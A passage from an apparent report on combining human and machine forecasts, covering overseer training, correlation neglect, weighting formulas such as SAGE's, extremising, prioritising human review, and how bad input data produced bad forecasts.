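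After the course, the trained forecasters were more accurate than the untrained ones by 0.56 standard deviations. If that figure refers to people's average scores, a randomly chosen trained forecaster would beat a randomly chosen untrained one about 65% of the time. The researchers also compared the groups' accuracy before the course to check that the trained group had not started out better.

The course came in an animated and a static version. People who saw the animated version were significantly more accurate. The published test statistic implies a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, if the two groups were of similar size. The animated group also attempted about 5% more questions and made slightly more forecasts on each, so the animation may have worked partly by keeping people interested.

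Judging from the statistics, about 412 people took one version or the other, leaving at most 135 of SAGE's 547 forecasters for the comparison group. With groups of those sizes, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.56 is roughly 0.36 to 0.76. A benefit of 0.56 is large for half an hour, given that SAGE's official lead over the control group was 0.126, although that figure compares combined forecasts rather than individuals.

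The experiment did not show which part of the course worked. Benjamin and colleagues report forecasting accuracy, but not whether training changed the weight people gave to the models. About a third of SAGE's forecasters never saw a model forecast, so lessons on when to trust one could hardly have helped them. If they gained as much as the others, the gain probably came from the lessons on probability, but the paper does not report their results separately.

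The explanations of SAGE's models are also out of date. A reviewer of a language-model forecaster needs to know that the system may have misread the question or relied on an old article, not how a time-series method extends a trend. The lessons on probability should transfer more easily.

An organisation that wants to measure the effect of its course should assign places at random. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe an HFC comparison in which people chose whether to take the training. Those who completed it were ahead by 0.42 standard deviations, partly because better forecasters were more willing to take it.

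Teaching people about a particular machine's strengths and weaknesses may be harder than teaching probability. In an earlier project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), researchers developed training that, according to the US National Science Foundation, introduced people to an AI gradually by imitating how they would use it in practice. MIT reports that only half of the people trained formed an accurate picture of when the AI was reliable. Even they were right only 63% of the time and did not always follow the rules they had learned. A quiz at the end of a course is therefore poor evidence that overseers will behave differently, and their later decisions are a better test. The lessons will also need checking whenever the organisation changes its model.

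### When the AI repeats what the overseer already knows

An overseer can trust an AI the right amount overall and still misread its agreement in a particular case. The press release discussed earlier described this problem. The study behind it, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), uses a mathematical model to explain when the problem reduces accuracy. In the model, a person combines their own evidence with an AI's to answer a yes-or-no question. The central quantity is the overlap, λ, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Correlation neglect is economists' term for treating the two sources as independent regardless of overlap.

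The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because independent evidence adds up on that scale. If the person and the AI are equally capable, each source should get a weight of 1/(1 + λ). In the earlier example, where both said 70%, a person with correlation neglect goes up to 84% however much the evidence overlaps, which is correct only if there is no overlap. If the person already had half of the AI's evidence (λ = 0.5), each weight falls to two thirds and the correct answer is 76%, while with complete overlap it stays at 70%.

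The formulas in Kong and colleagues also show when this mistake makes AI assistance harmful. The following figures apply them to a person who is right 70% of the time alone, ignores the overlap completely and otherwise trusts the AI fully:

| Overlap | AI makes the person less accurate | Person with AI beats both | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Never | AI is right less than 75% of the time | AI is right at least 75% of the time |
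| 90% | AI is right less than 68% of the time | AI is right 68–71% of the time | AI is right more than 71% of the time |

High overlap therefore leaves almost no range of AI accuracy in which the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which applies the same idea to estimates of a quantity, separates two reasons for this: overlapping evidence adds less information, and the person then counts it twice.

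Trusting the AI less reduces the second problem. In the example with 90% overlap, a person who gave the AI half as much weight would benefit from any AI that was right more than 66% of the time, instead of 68%. But they would also make poorer use of a strong AI, which would start to outperform the pair at a slightly lower accuracy.

These results are mathematical, but when Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, an existing experiment, they found a different main problem. Online workers in ChatBench answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, stated their confidence, and then saw an answer from one of two language models. The analysis covered 2,199 answers from 315 people.

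| Percentage of answers correct | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, the stronger model | 88.4 | 85.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, the weaker model | 78.7 | 79.5 |

Without help, people were right 61.2% of the time, so both models greatly improved their answers. But people with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone, and people with Llama did only slightly better than Llama alone, a difference that could easily be chance. On average, people gave the AI's evidence only 28.5% of the weight that an ideal reasoner would (95% interval 24.6 to 32.2%). This figure applies to log-odds, so it isn't comparable with the 14% weight in SAGE.

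People followed GPT-4o 70% of the time when their first answer differed from its answer. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be correct, given the person's confidence and GPT-4o's accuracy on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o 92% of the time and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. When the AI was Llama, the same kind of rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than people were. People could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong, which the rule could not do.

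The data also ruled out complete correlation neglect but could not show how much people allowed for overlap. The overlap was only about 7% with GPT-4o and 13% with Llama. It was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. Because the overlap was so small, the experiment provides only weak evidence about how people handle repeated information, though its evidence that they gave the AI too little weight is strong.

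Forecasting may be harder than a multiple-choice test, because a reviewer and an AI that search for news about the same election will often find the same articles, so their information could overlap much more. There is other evidence that people handle overlap badly. In an interview published by MIT, a researcher says that people fail to account for the correlation between their own information and the AI's, and suggests training them to combine several pieces of evidence.

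The WebWire release recommends warning people about the AI where correlation neglect is high and encouraging them to use it where neglect is low. A general warning could easily backfire, because the ChatBench workers already trusted the AI too little and a warning would probably have made them reject more correct answers. In a more specific exercise, overseers would receive an AI forecast with its sources and mark any evidence that was new to them before revising their own number. If they mark nothing, the AI's agreement is no reason for them to become more confident.

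## Weighting human and machine forecasts in one number

Overseers who see a machine's forecast often give it too little or too much weight. An organisation can avoid relying on them to choose the weight by collecting the human and machine forecasts separately and combining them with a formula. SAGE did this every day for every open question.

### How SAGE averaged its human forecasts

SAGE's formula first combined the human forecasts into one probability. Benjamin and colleagues describe how it kept only the most recent 40% of the forecasts on a question (the latest 20 out of 50, for example) and discounted older forecasts within that group exponentially. With a half-life of ten days, for example, a 20-day-old forecast would count a quarter as much as a new one. Without these steps, someone who answered in April and never came back would still influence the combined forecast in August.

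The formula also gave more weight to forecasters who had a good record, updated often and in small steps, or wrote longer explanations with more sources and numbers. Long explanations are probably a weaker signal now that anyone can have a language model write them.

Huang, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020), in *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation*, give a simpler version of the SAGE team's weighting as a formula:

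weight of a forecast = d × s^γ

Here d is the discount for age, s is 1 divided by the person's average Brier score, and γ sets how much skill matters. If one person averages 0.2 and another 0.4, the better one counts twice as much when γ is 1 and four times as much when γ is 2. SAGE's best version widened the differences between people's weights as the season went on and their records became more reliable.

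SAGE then made two corrections for confidence. Individuals tend to be overconfident, so the formula moved their forecasts towards the middle. Averages tend to be underconfident, so it moved the combined forecast back towards 0 or 1.

### Counting the machine as eight forecasters

SAGE used two rules for weighting the machine's forecast. The initial rule gave the machine a fixed weight relative to the whole crowd. If that weight was a quarter of the crowd's, for example, the machine had a 20% share of the final number. Most versions in the second trial, including the best one, instead counted the machine as several forecasters of average skill. The best version counted it as eight forecasters on time-series questions and four on other questions, where SAGE's models were less sophisticated.

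Suppose the people's combined forecast is 30% and the machine's is 60%. With five forecasters, the later rule gives (5 × 30% + 8 × 60%) / 13, or about 48%. With 40 forecasters, it gives 35%.

| Forecasters | Machine counts a quarter as much as the crowd | Machine counts as eight people | Machine counts as four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 48% | 43% |
| 40 | 36% | 35% | 33% |
| 150 | 36% | 32% | 31% |

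This calculation counts people by their weights. If forty people's forecasts are so old that each counts a quarter as much, they count as ten people, and the result is about 43%. The machine therefore had more influence when few people had answered, when their forecasts were old, or when the active forecasters had poor records.

In the second trial, the machine's weight was usually small. The best version drew on an average of about 384 human forecasts per question by the time the question closed, and 40% of those is about 154. If each of those 154 counted as one person, the machine's share was about 5%, although discounting older forecasts would have raised it. This helps explain why adding the machine at this stage improved the scores so little.

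The later rule has a statistical justification, which assumes that people's errors, measured from the best forecast the evidence allows, are independent of each other and of the machine's. Averaging the forecasts of n people then divides their error variance by n. The best weight on the machine is k/(n + k), where k is one person's error variance divided by the machine's. Setting k to eight assumes that the machine is as accurate as the average of eight independent people.

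But people who read the same news make some of the same errors. If any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average of 40 people is only as accurate as the average of about eight independent ones. A machine worth eight people should then get half the weight instead of 17%. SAGE's team set its initial weights by testing them on past questions, so the weights may partly account for these shared errors. But they were set for paid online workers and simple statistical models, so an organisation with five analysts and a language model needs its own value for k.

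### Deleting forecasters to simulate a shortage

A system that takes on more questions with the same people will get fewer human forecasts on each. To simulate this, Benjamin and colleagues randomly removed forecasters from the questions that SAGE's strongest model had forecast. They then recalculated the combined forecast with and without the machine forecast, using 20 simulations. Accuracy fell as the crowd shrank, but less so when the machine forecast was included.

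Counting the machine as eight people provides this protection automatically, because its share rises from 17% to 62% as a crowd shrinks from 40 people to five. The simulation may understate the benefit, because some of the remaining forecasters had seen a model's forecast, so the version without the machine still contained some of its information. But the simulation removed people at random, which left a typical group of online workers. An organisation with only five forecasters may have chosen them carefully, and would then lose less without the machine.

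### Why the best version extremised lightly

On a yes-or-no question, the usual formula for extremising a probability p is

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

A power a of 1.5 moves the 35% in the example to about 28%. A power of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a power below 1 moves it towards 50%, so a power of 0.8 gives about 38%.

Benjamin and colleagues describe SAGE's adjustment only in words, but Huang and colleagues identify the formula behind the team's weighted averages as Karmarkar's equation. Satopää (2014) traces the technique to Karmarkar's 1978 work. For two options, the equation is the same as the formula above. For C options, it moves probabilities away from 1/C rather than 50%. On a question with four options, a power of 1.5 raises 35% to about 40% if the other three are equally likely, because 35% is above the even share of 25%.

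The order of the steps matters when there are few people. SAGE adjusted the human forecast before adding the machine's. With 40 people, the combined forecast in the example is about 28% in either order. With five, it is about 45% if the people's 30% is extremised before mixing, and 48% if the final mixture is extremised instead.

Averaged forecasts need extremising partly because people have different evidence, as explained earlier, and partly because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that these limits make random errors near the ends of the scale pull the average towards 50%. If the right answer is 95%, for example, a forecaster can be 20 points too low but not 20 points too high.

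Choosing the power is harder. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* cites research on geopolitical questions that found best values from 1.161 to 3.921. Those values would turn the same 35% into anything from 33% to 8%. The paper warns, however, that the power is one more number an analyst has to choose.

SAGE's best version used a power below 1 at the start of the season and raised it gradually until it was extremising lightly by the end. This gave it an advantage over the control's formula, which extremised more. Benjamin and colleagues do not test why extremising less worked better, but there are two likely reasons. Early in the season, skilled forecasters could not yet be identified, so overconfident ones had more influence. The forecasters also relied on many of the same public sources, and overlapping evidence does not justify the extra confidence that extremising adds.

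Huang and colleagues' results also show how extremising can fail. On 375 questions, a recency-weighted average had a mean Brier score of 0.321. Extremising it improved the median from 0.249 to 0.212, but it also increased the spread of scores, so the mean improved only to 0.319. A few confident mistakes cancelled nearly all of the gain on typical questions. Weighting people by their past accuracy then lowered the mean to 0.304.

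Language models often need a stronger correction, because many hedge towards 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that averages several language-model forecasts and then applies a power of about 1.73. This improved the average's score from 0.114 to 0.108. These scores, and those for language models in the rest of this section, use the scale with one squared term. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, reports that recalibrating bots improved their scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

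The right power also depends on the people. Alur and colleagues found that superforecasters' median forecasts would have scored best with a power of 1.72, a much stronger adjustment than the one that suited SAGE's crowd. An organisation should therefore calibrate each source separately before mixing them, or the weights will partly reflect which source gives less extreme probabilities.

### Why simple weighting beat most learned methods

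SAGE's team also tried machine-learning methods that combined forecasts using many inputs, such as the wording of the question and of people's reasons. Most did worse than the simple weighting. Benjamin and colleagues blame a lack of training data, since few questions had resolved early in the season. New data sources also kept arriving, so the methods needed retraining.

Estimating how much weight to give each forecast can add more error than combining them removes. In an earlier example, the people and the machine typically differed by 20 percentage points, and the best mixture lowered the machine's squared error by 0.0025. An analyst has to estimate that mixture from past questions, and the estimate will be slightly wrong. As a rough calculation, if the average squared error is 0.16, a weight estimated from n questions adds about 0.16/n to the error on new ones. With 50 questions that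 is 0.0032, more than the whole gain. The analyst needs 64 questions to break even, and each additional weight adds about the same amount of error again.

Tiwari and colleagues built similar caution into their method. It left the existing forecast unchanged until 150 questions had resolved. After that, it blended the overall weights with separate weights for each market or crowd, and both sets counted equally once that market or crowd had 50 resolved questions. Four methods that were more flexible did not perform significantly better, even on 4,974 questions.

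The exception among SAGE's learned methods was anchor attention, which Huang and colleagues developed. It turns each forecast into a list of numbers representing the probabilities, the person or model that made them, and circumstances such as how many people have answered. It also turns the question's text into a list of numbers, called the anchor. It compares the two lists to score each forecast's relevance, then converts the scores into weights. During training, it adjusts the lists to reduce the Brier score, so it can learn, for instance, that a certain person is good at forecasting prices but bad at forecasting elections. A standard attention model would compare every forecast with the latest one and could give that one too much weight.

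Anchor attention had a mean Brier score of 0.251 on the 375 questions, 17% better than the best weighted average. But Huang and colleagues trained it on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, so it always had about 300 resolved questions to learn from. A live system would start with none and would have to use a simple rule until enough questions had resolved.

Machine forecasts added little to the formula's accuracy. On questions with both kinds of forecast, it scored 0.297 with human forecasts alone, 0.318 with machine forecasts alone and 0.290 with both (lower is better). When Huang and colleagues removed the information about who had made each forecast, adding the machine forecasts did not help at all. This suggests that a formula can benefit from machine forecasts only if it can distinguish them from human ones.

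### Mixing human forecasts with language models

The tests from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) compared the median forecast of a group of language models with the median of a human crowd on 31 questions and found the two about equally accurate. The same year, Halawi and colleagues found that putting 20% of the weight on a language model and the rest on the crowd could beat either alone.

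Later tests gave mixed results. Alur and colleagues combined their system with prediction-market prices, which summarise the views of many traders. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) averaged the forecasts of four recent language models and combined that average with market prices on 144 questions that opened in September 2026.

| Test | AI alone | Market alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
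| Alur and colleagues, 76 questions from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Alur and colleagues, 322 harder questions, each at five dates | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| Tao and colleagues, equal weights | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.189 |
| Tao and colleagues, 20% on AI | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.179 |

On the harder questions in Alur and colleagues, the best mixture of AI and market forecasts gave the AI a third of the weight (95% interval 12 to 47%). The mixture did better than either alone, even though the AI was less accurate than the market. On the ForecastBench questions, the AI was more accurate than the market and got 87% of the weight, but the mixture did slightly worse than the AI alone. There were only 76 of these questions, so the interval for the AI's weight is wide (42 to 100%).

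In *ForecastGym*, adding the models' forecasts made the market's forecast worse at either weight. The models were as well calibrated as the market but only about half as good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Recalibration can't fix this, because the models lacked information. For a question about a new album's sales, the models' search results contained projections of at most 46,000 copies, while the market put the probability of sales above 50,000 close to 100%. The album sold 61,000. These models read a fixed set of search results, so a system that does its own research might have contributed more.

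A language model may improve the forecasts of a smaller crowd more than those of a prediction market. Tiwari and colleagues tested four fairly weak models without web search. Adding the models' forecasts improved those of INFER, a crowd-forecasting site, by 7% and crowd forecasts from ForecastBench by 5%. The improvement for the prediction market Polymarket was less than 1% and not statistically significant.

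The models' weight also fell as participation rose, from 20% in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants to 3% in the quarter with the most. SAGE's rule of counting a machine as a fixed number of people also lowers the machine's weight as more people take part. A team of five analysts is much closer in size to the small crowds than to a busy market, so a language model probably deserves a larger weight there than it received in these market tests.

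### Changing the weights as the machine improves

An organisation can estimate the best weight from three averages over its resolved questions: the people's squared error, the machine's squared error, and the squared disagreement between them, D. Rearranging the formula in Tiwari and colleagues gives

best weight on people = 1/2 − (people's error − machine's error) / (2D)

If the human and machine forecasts are equally accurate, they should get equal weights. As the machine becomes more accurate than people, the weight on the human forecast should fall, reaching zero when the gap in their errors equals D. An equal-weight average is less accurate than the machine's forecast alone once the gap exceeds half of D.

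In this example, the people's squared error stays at 0.17 and the two sources typically differ by 20 points, so D is 0.04:

| Machine's error | Best weight on people | Error with equal weights | Error with best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 75% | 0.170 | 0.168 |
| 0.17 | 50% | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 0.15 | 25% | 0.150 | 0.148 |
| 0.13 | 0% | 0.140 | 0.130 |
| 0.11 | 0% | 0.130 | 0.110 |

With the machine at 0.15, an equal average is no more accurate than the machine alone. At 0.13 or below, the average is less accurate than the machine. A manager might not notice, because the average still beats the people in every row except the first, where it equals them.

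Applying the same formula to the *ForecastGym* results, with the market as the stronger source, gives the language models a best weight of about −0.13. In practice this means a weight of zero, although the standard error with 144 questions is about 0.2, so a small positive weight is still possible.

When a model forecasts much better than people do, combining their forecasts may not improve on the model alone. In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and language models to predict which of 30 Kickstarter projects would raise the most money. The best model ordered 79% of pairs correctly, compared with roughly 60% for the best person. None of the human–AI combinations tested beat that model. The people were managers and investors working from the same project descriptions as the models, so they had no private information to add.

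An organisation therefore has to revisit its weights whenever it changes its AI. Under SAGE's rule, that means raising the number of people the machine counts as. If a new machine should count as 80 forecasters instead of eight, its share of the total weight alongside a team of five should rise from 62% to 94%.

Old questions are a poor basis for setting the new weight. SAGE's team could test a time-series model on the past by cutting off the data at the right date, but a language model that searches the web may find the answer. Tao and colleagues repeated searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, using filters that should have excluded later pages. With one search service, the results nearly revealed the outcome on 92% of the questions. A model that read them scored 0.080 (lower is better), compared with 0.224 when it used search results saved while the questions were open.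 Basing the AI's weight on the 0.080 would make it far too high. It is safer to run the new system alongside the old one on open questions and change the weight gradually as they resolve.

An organisation that uses several AI systems can also give them too much weight. If it counts each of five models as eight people, they get as much weight as 40 people, even if all five read the same articles and make the same mistakes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tested combinations of language models on 113 Metaculus questions and found that the best combinations used models that were both accurate and different from each other. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a weaker forecaster with different errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one. The simplest precaution is to average the models' forecasts first and give that average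 a single weight when combining it with the people's forecasts.

### When the formula counts the machine twice

The weights above assume that people forecast without seeing the machine's number. If they have seen it, the machine gets more weight than intended, as in the earlier example where half became 72%. Its total weight is

w + (1 − w) × v

where w is its weight in the formula and v is the weight that people gave it themselves.

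SAGE had only a small version of this problem. Volunteers in the first trial gave the machine a weight of about 14%. In the second trial, only a third of the forecasters behind the best version could see model forecasts, so if those who saw them gave them a similar weight, v was about 5%. With 40 forecasters, this would raise the machine's weight from the intended 17% to about 21%. If everyone had seen the machine's forecast and given it 44% of the weight, as in the pathology experiment described earlier, its total weight would have been 53%.

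The extra weight may improve accuracy if the machine is better than the people, but the organisation has not chosen it and may not know how large it is. To give people's own views a share b of the final number, the formula's weight on the machine should be 1 − b/(1 − v). For an even split with v at 44%, that weight is only 11%. No ordinary weighted average can give people's own views more than 56%, because the machine already accounts for 44% of their forecasts. Weights fitted to past results allow for double counting on average, but they become wrong if people start to trust the machine more.

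The same thing happens in reverse when the machine sees the human forecast. Tiwari and colleagues showed their language models the existing forecast before asking for a probability:

| | Without the existing forecast | With the existing forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Language models' squared error | 0.102 | 0.098 |
| Correlation with the existing forecast | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Typical disagreement | 12.6 points | 7.2 points |
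| Best weight on the language models | 13% | 6% |
| Improvement from mixing | 0.0015 | 0.0007 |

The models became more accurate but only half as useful to the mixture. Tiwari and colleagues think imitation is a likely cause, though their test does not prove it. In *ForecastGym*, showing a model the market price similarly cut its disagreement with the market by about half. The model's score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's. An organisation that compares AI systems only by their individual accuracy could therefore choose the one that copies its analysts most closely.

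This may also explain why the market added nothing in one of the tests by Alur and colleagues. Their system scored 0.075 on the ForecastBench questions with access to the market price and 0.085 without it. The score in the mixing test was also 0.075, so the AI's forecasts probably already used the price. If so, the 87% weight is a poor guide to how much weight to give an AI that forecasts without the market price.

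## Directing human attention and catching bad inputs

An organisation usually has more machine forecasts than its people can review, so it has to choose which ones they review. SAGE's team steered forecasters towards certain questions and tried to predict which machine forecasts would be bad. Later researchers tested a simpler method, getting a second opinion only when a person and the machine disagreed. None of these methods reliably catches forecasts based on the wrong data, so someone has to check the data itself.

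### Matching forecasters to questions

SAGE had dozens of questions open at any time, and its forecasters chose which ones to answer. The standard list ranked questions by closing date and popularity, but some forecasters instead saw a personal ranking from a recommender. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the recommender used each person's results on past questions with similar wording and their activity on other questions. It also moved neglected questions up the list and hid popular ones once the forecasts on them had converged.

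The personal rankings made no consistent difference for about two months, while the system learned people's skills and preferences. After that, people with personal rankings did better than people with the standard list, and their advantage in Brier score settled at around 7%.

That figure may overstate how much the matching helped. The recommender also excluded people who tended to forecast early and badly, which alone would improve a group's average. It could also have led people to easier questions, and the paper does not report whether the 7% was adjusted for difficulty. A stricter test would give personal rankings to a random half of the reviewers, then compare the two halves' combined forecasts on every question, including the ones few people want to answer.

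### Asking for fewer forecasts

The team also simulated what would have happened if SAGE had collected fewer forecasts. One rule dropped a percentage of the worst forecasters each time a batch of questions resolved. Another did the same and also capped the number of forecasts on popular questions.

| Rule | Brier score | Forecasts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.397 | 100% |
| Cut at random | 0.402 | 62% |
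| Drop weak forecasters | 0.376 | 61% |
| Drop weak forecasters and cap popular questions | 0.375 | 38% |

Dropping forecasters with weak past results gave a score about 6% better than dropping forecasts at random. The random cut is a fair comparison only for this rule, because both kept about the same number of forecasts. The cap then removed more than a third of the remaining forecasts without reducing accuracy.

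Capping the number of forecasters per question works because extra forecasts on the same question soon add little accuracy. If any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, the error variance of the average of n people's forecasts is 0.1 + 0.9/n times that of one person's forecast. If five people move from a question with 40 forecasters to one with five, this multiple rises from 0.123 to 0.126 on the first question and falls from 0.28 to 0.19 on the second.

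The simulation is good evidence that SAGE collected many forecasts it did not need. It also avoided an obvious form of hindsight, because it scored forecasters only on questions that had already resolved. But the paper does not report whether the team decided how many people to drop, and where to set the cap, before seeing the results.

A simulation like this can only delete forecasts that people made, so it cannot show how well they would have done on the neglected questions, where they might have known less or lost interest. The remaining forecasters could also read comments and see charts of the group's consensus, so their forecasts may contain information from people the simulation removed. A real system without those people might do worse than the simulated one.

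The gain from dropping weak forecasters may also overlap with the gain from weighting them less. The simulation's starting score of 0.397 is much worse than the 0.3065 of SAGE's best official version, so the simulation probably combined forecasts more simply. An organisation whose formula already gives weak forecasters little weight should expect a smaller improvement from dropping them.

A cap can also backfire if it leaves a question with outdated forecasts after news arrives. Capping the number of people on a question and letting them keep updating is safer.

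### Predicting which machine forecasts will be bad

SAGE's team also trained a filter to identify machine forecasts that would score clearly worse than giving every answer the same probability. It reached an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the filter described earlier, which was meant to predict when the machine would beat people.

An AUC of 0.69 means the filter would rate a randomly chosen bad forecast as riskier than a randomly chosen good one 69% of the time. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of bad forecasts a filter catches against the share of good ones it flags by mistake, at every cut-off.

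To see what these values mean for a reviewer, suppose that 20 of 100 machine forecasts are bad and that the filter's ratings follow normal distributions. The reviewer checks the forecasts with the highest risk ratings first:

| AUC | Bad forecasts found by checking 20 | Bad forecasts found by checking 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 4 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.69 | 8 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 13 | 19 |

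At 0.69, the reviewer finds about twice as many bad forecasts in the first 20 checked as random selection would, but still misses 12 others. Such a filter is useful for deciding what to check first, but it would be a poor automatic block because 12 of the 20 forecasts it stopped would be sound.

Even the 0.69 is uncertain. If the test covered 150 forecasts, 30 of them bad, the 95% interval would run from about 0.58 to 0.80. Benjamin and colleagues thought the filter might have been good enough to use if the experiment had continued, but they never got to use it.

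Withholding suspect forecasts can also change how people make their own judgments. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which some clinicians saw an AI's inaccurate predictions, while others instead saw a message that the AI was abstaining. Withholding the predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led clinicians to miss more conditions. A system that withholds a forecast should therefore make clear that the question still needs an answer.

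Language models can do some of this checking. In *The Forecast Critic* (2025), researchers deliberately spoiled time-series forecasts and asked models to find the faulty ones. The models were very good at spotting unrealistic trends and fairly good at spotting sudden spikes. They struggled with stretched or compressed forecasts, which human experts found easy to spot. The human checker beat every model on every kind of fault. Those models are now old, so an organisation should repeat the test with a current one before deciding how much checking to leave to people.

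A reviewer doesn't have to check all of a forecast either. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) uses the example of academic peer review, in which an AI rates a paper on factors such as novelty, soundness and clarity. A rule selects a few of those factors for a person to rate as well, and a formula combines all the ratings into a prediction. Similarly, a forecasting system could have a person confirm the latest oil figure and do the rest of the calculation itself.

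### Calling in a second person

Disagreement is a simpler guide to where a second opinion might help, and using it requires no training data. The yes-or-no rule from Berger and colleagues, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree, accepts an answer when one person and the machine independently agree, and otherwise lets a second person decide. If the person is right with probability h, the machine with probability m, and their errors are independent, then

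chance of needing a second person = h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)

A person who is right 65% of the time and a machine that is right 80% of the time disagree on 41% of questions, so the rule needs an average of 1.41 human decisions per question. A three-person vote that stops once two people agree needs 2.46.

The rule beat a three-person vote by about 10 percentage points on the HFC questions, but by only 4.5 points on the ForecastBench questions (95% interval 2.8 to 6.3). Berger and colleagues also found that the rule beat votes by groups of up to 15 people. But an organisation that now has one reviewer per forecast would need more human time to adopt it, and the machine alone was more accurate in both datasets.

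The same example shows where the rule fails. Out of 1,000 questions, it would get about 214 wrong:

- On 98, both people are wrong and overrule a correct machine.
- On 70, the first person and the machine are both wrong, so nobody looks again.
- On 46, the first person is right, but the second sides with a mistaken machine.

People's answers in the HFC data were far from independent. Berger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Kappa was typically about 0.70 higher between two people than between a person and the machine. A second person who had read the same news would therefore often give the same answer as the first, so an organisation might do better to choose someone with different sources or expertise.

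A lower cut-off makes the rule more cautious about events that would have serious consequences if missed. Suppose the machine estimates a 30% chance of a disease outbreak. With the usual cut-off of 50%, that counts as a no, and if the first reviewer also says no, nobody else checks the forecast. With a cut-off of 20%, it counts as a yes, so if the first reviewer says no, a second person checks it. This catches more real outbreaks but also raises more false alarms.

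Reviewers can prioritize forecasts by how far the human's and the machine's probabilities differ. If one of the two probabilities is correct, using the other worsens the expected Brier score by twice the square of the gap between them. That is 0.02 for a gap of 10 percentage points and 0.32, or 16 times as much, for a gap of 40.

This approach cannot find an error that the person and the model share. The HFC participants in Berger and colleagues' test had not seen model forecasts, but on some questions they had seen charts from the same automated data system that supplied the models. If a chart was wrong, the person and the model could easily give the same wrong answer, and no second person would be called in.

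### How bad data produced bad forecasts

Benjamin and colleagues trace the second trial's data problems to several causes. The OECD and OPEC sometimes revised past figures when they published new ones, so a series that was correct when SAGE downloaded it could later be wrong. Technical faults in the team's system introduced errors into monthly counts built from ACLED's records of individual events. On other questions, the team used data that was not well suited to a time-series model because it wanted to cover as many questions as possible.

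Beger and Ward report that in the first trial, a change at the source of the influenza data stopped the charts from updating, and the system then showed no machine forecast for those questions. Withholding the forecast was probably the right response to missing data, and an organisation could make it a rule.

Bad data often leads to extreme forecasts because a time-series model estimates its uncertainty from past changes in the series and doesn't allow for the possibility that the series itself is wrong. Suppose a question has three answer bands for output: below 4.4 million barrels a day, 4.4 to 4.5 million, and above 4.5 million. True output is 4.45 million, and the model's forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.05 million. With the right data, the model gives the middle band 68% and gets an ordinary Brier score of about 0.15. If a substitute source puts output at 4.60 million, the model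 gives the top band 98% and scores about 1.91, close to the worst possible score of 2.

Several signs should prompt a check of the inputs:

- **An extreme probability.** A forecast near 0 or 100% deserves a check if the series has often moved by more than the distance to the next answer band, or if other forecasters are much less certain.
- **An old date.** The latest figure in the machine's data should match the source's latest release.
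- **Changed history.** If earlier figures no longer match what the source publishes, the source has revised them or the system has made an error.
- **A substitute source.** The machine's data should come from the source that will decide the question, with the same units and definitions.
- **A total built from separate records.** Someone should recount one recent month by hand.

Extreme probabilities are the easiest to search for, but many are correct, and bad data can also produce a moderate forecast. In the next example, the machine's score was only 0.25.

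### The Iraqi oil question

On the first trial's question about Iraqi oil production, the software used a substitute for OPEC's own figures, so both the chart and the machine's forecast were based on wrong data. Beger and Ward give the results for each group:

| Forecaster | What they saw | Average Brier score | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Chart only | 0.07 | 5 |
| Volunteers | Neither | 0.11 | 5 |
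| Paid workers | Chart and machine forecast | 0.18 | 87 |
| Machine | – | 0.25 | 14 |
| Paid workers | Neither | 0.35 | 23 |
| Volunteers | Chart and machine forecast | 0.45 | 21 |

Among the volunteers, seeing the machine's forecast looks very harmful. Those who saw it averaged 0.45, much worse than the 0.07 for those who saw only the chart. The rest of the table does not fit automation bias, which could otherwise explain this gap. Paid workers who saw the same bad forecast did better than those who did not. The volunteers with the best score had seen the same wrong chart. The volunteers who saw the machine's forecast also did worse than the machine, so copying its average forecast would have improved their score.

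The groups are also too small to support a firm conclusion. Five forecasts could come from one or two people, since participants could update their answers. The machine, the paid workers who saw neither aid, and the volunteers who saw both all differed significantly from the volunteers who saw only a chart. But repeated forecasts by the same people are not independent, which makes these differences look more certain than they are.

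Beger and Ward describe another question with wrong data, about the number of conflict events involving the Occupied Palestinian Territory in March 2018. Volunteers did badly on it regardless of what they had seen. Those who saw both the chart and the machine's forecast averaged a score of 1.11 (lower is better), as did those who saw neither. The chart-only group averaged 0.92 and the machine 1.00, but the chart-only group's lead over the others was not statistically significant.

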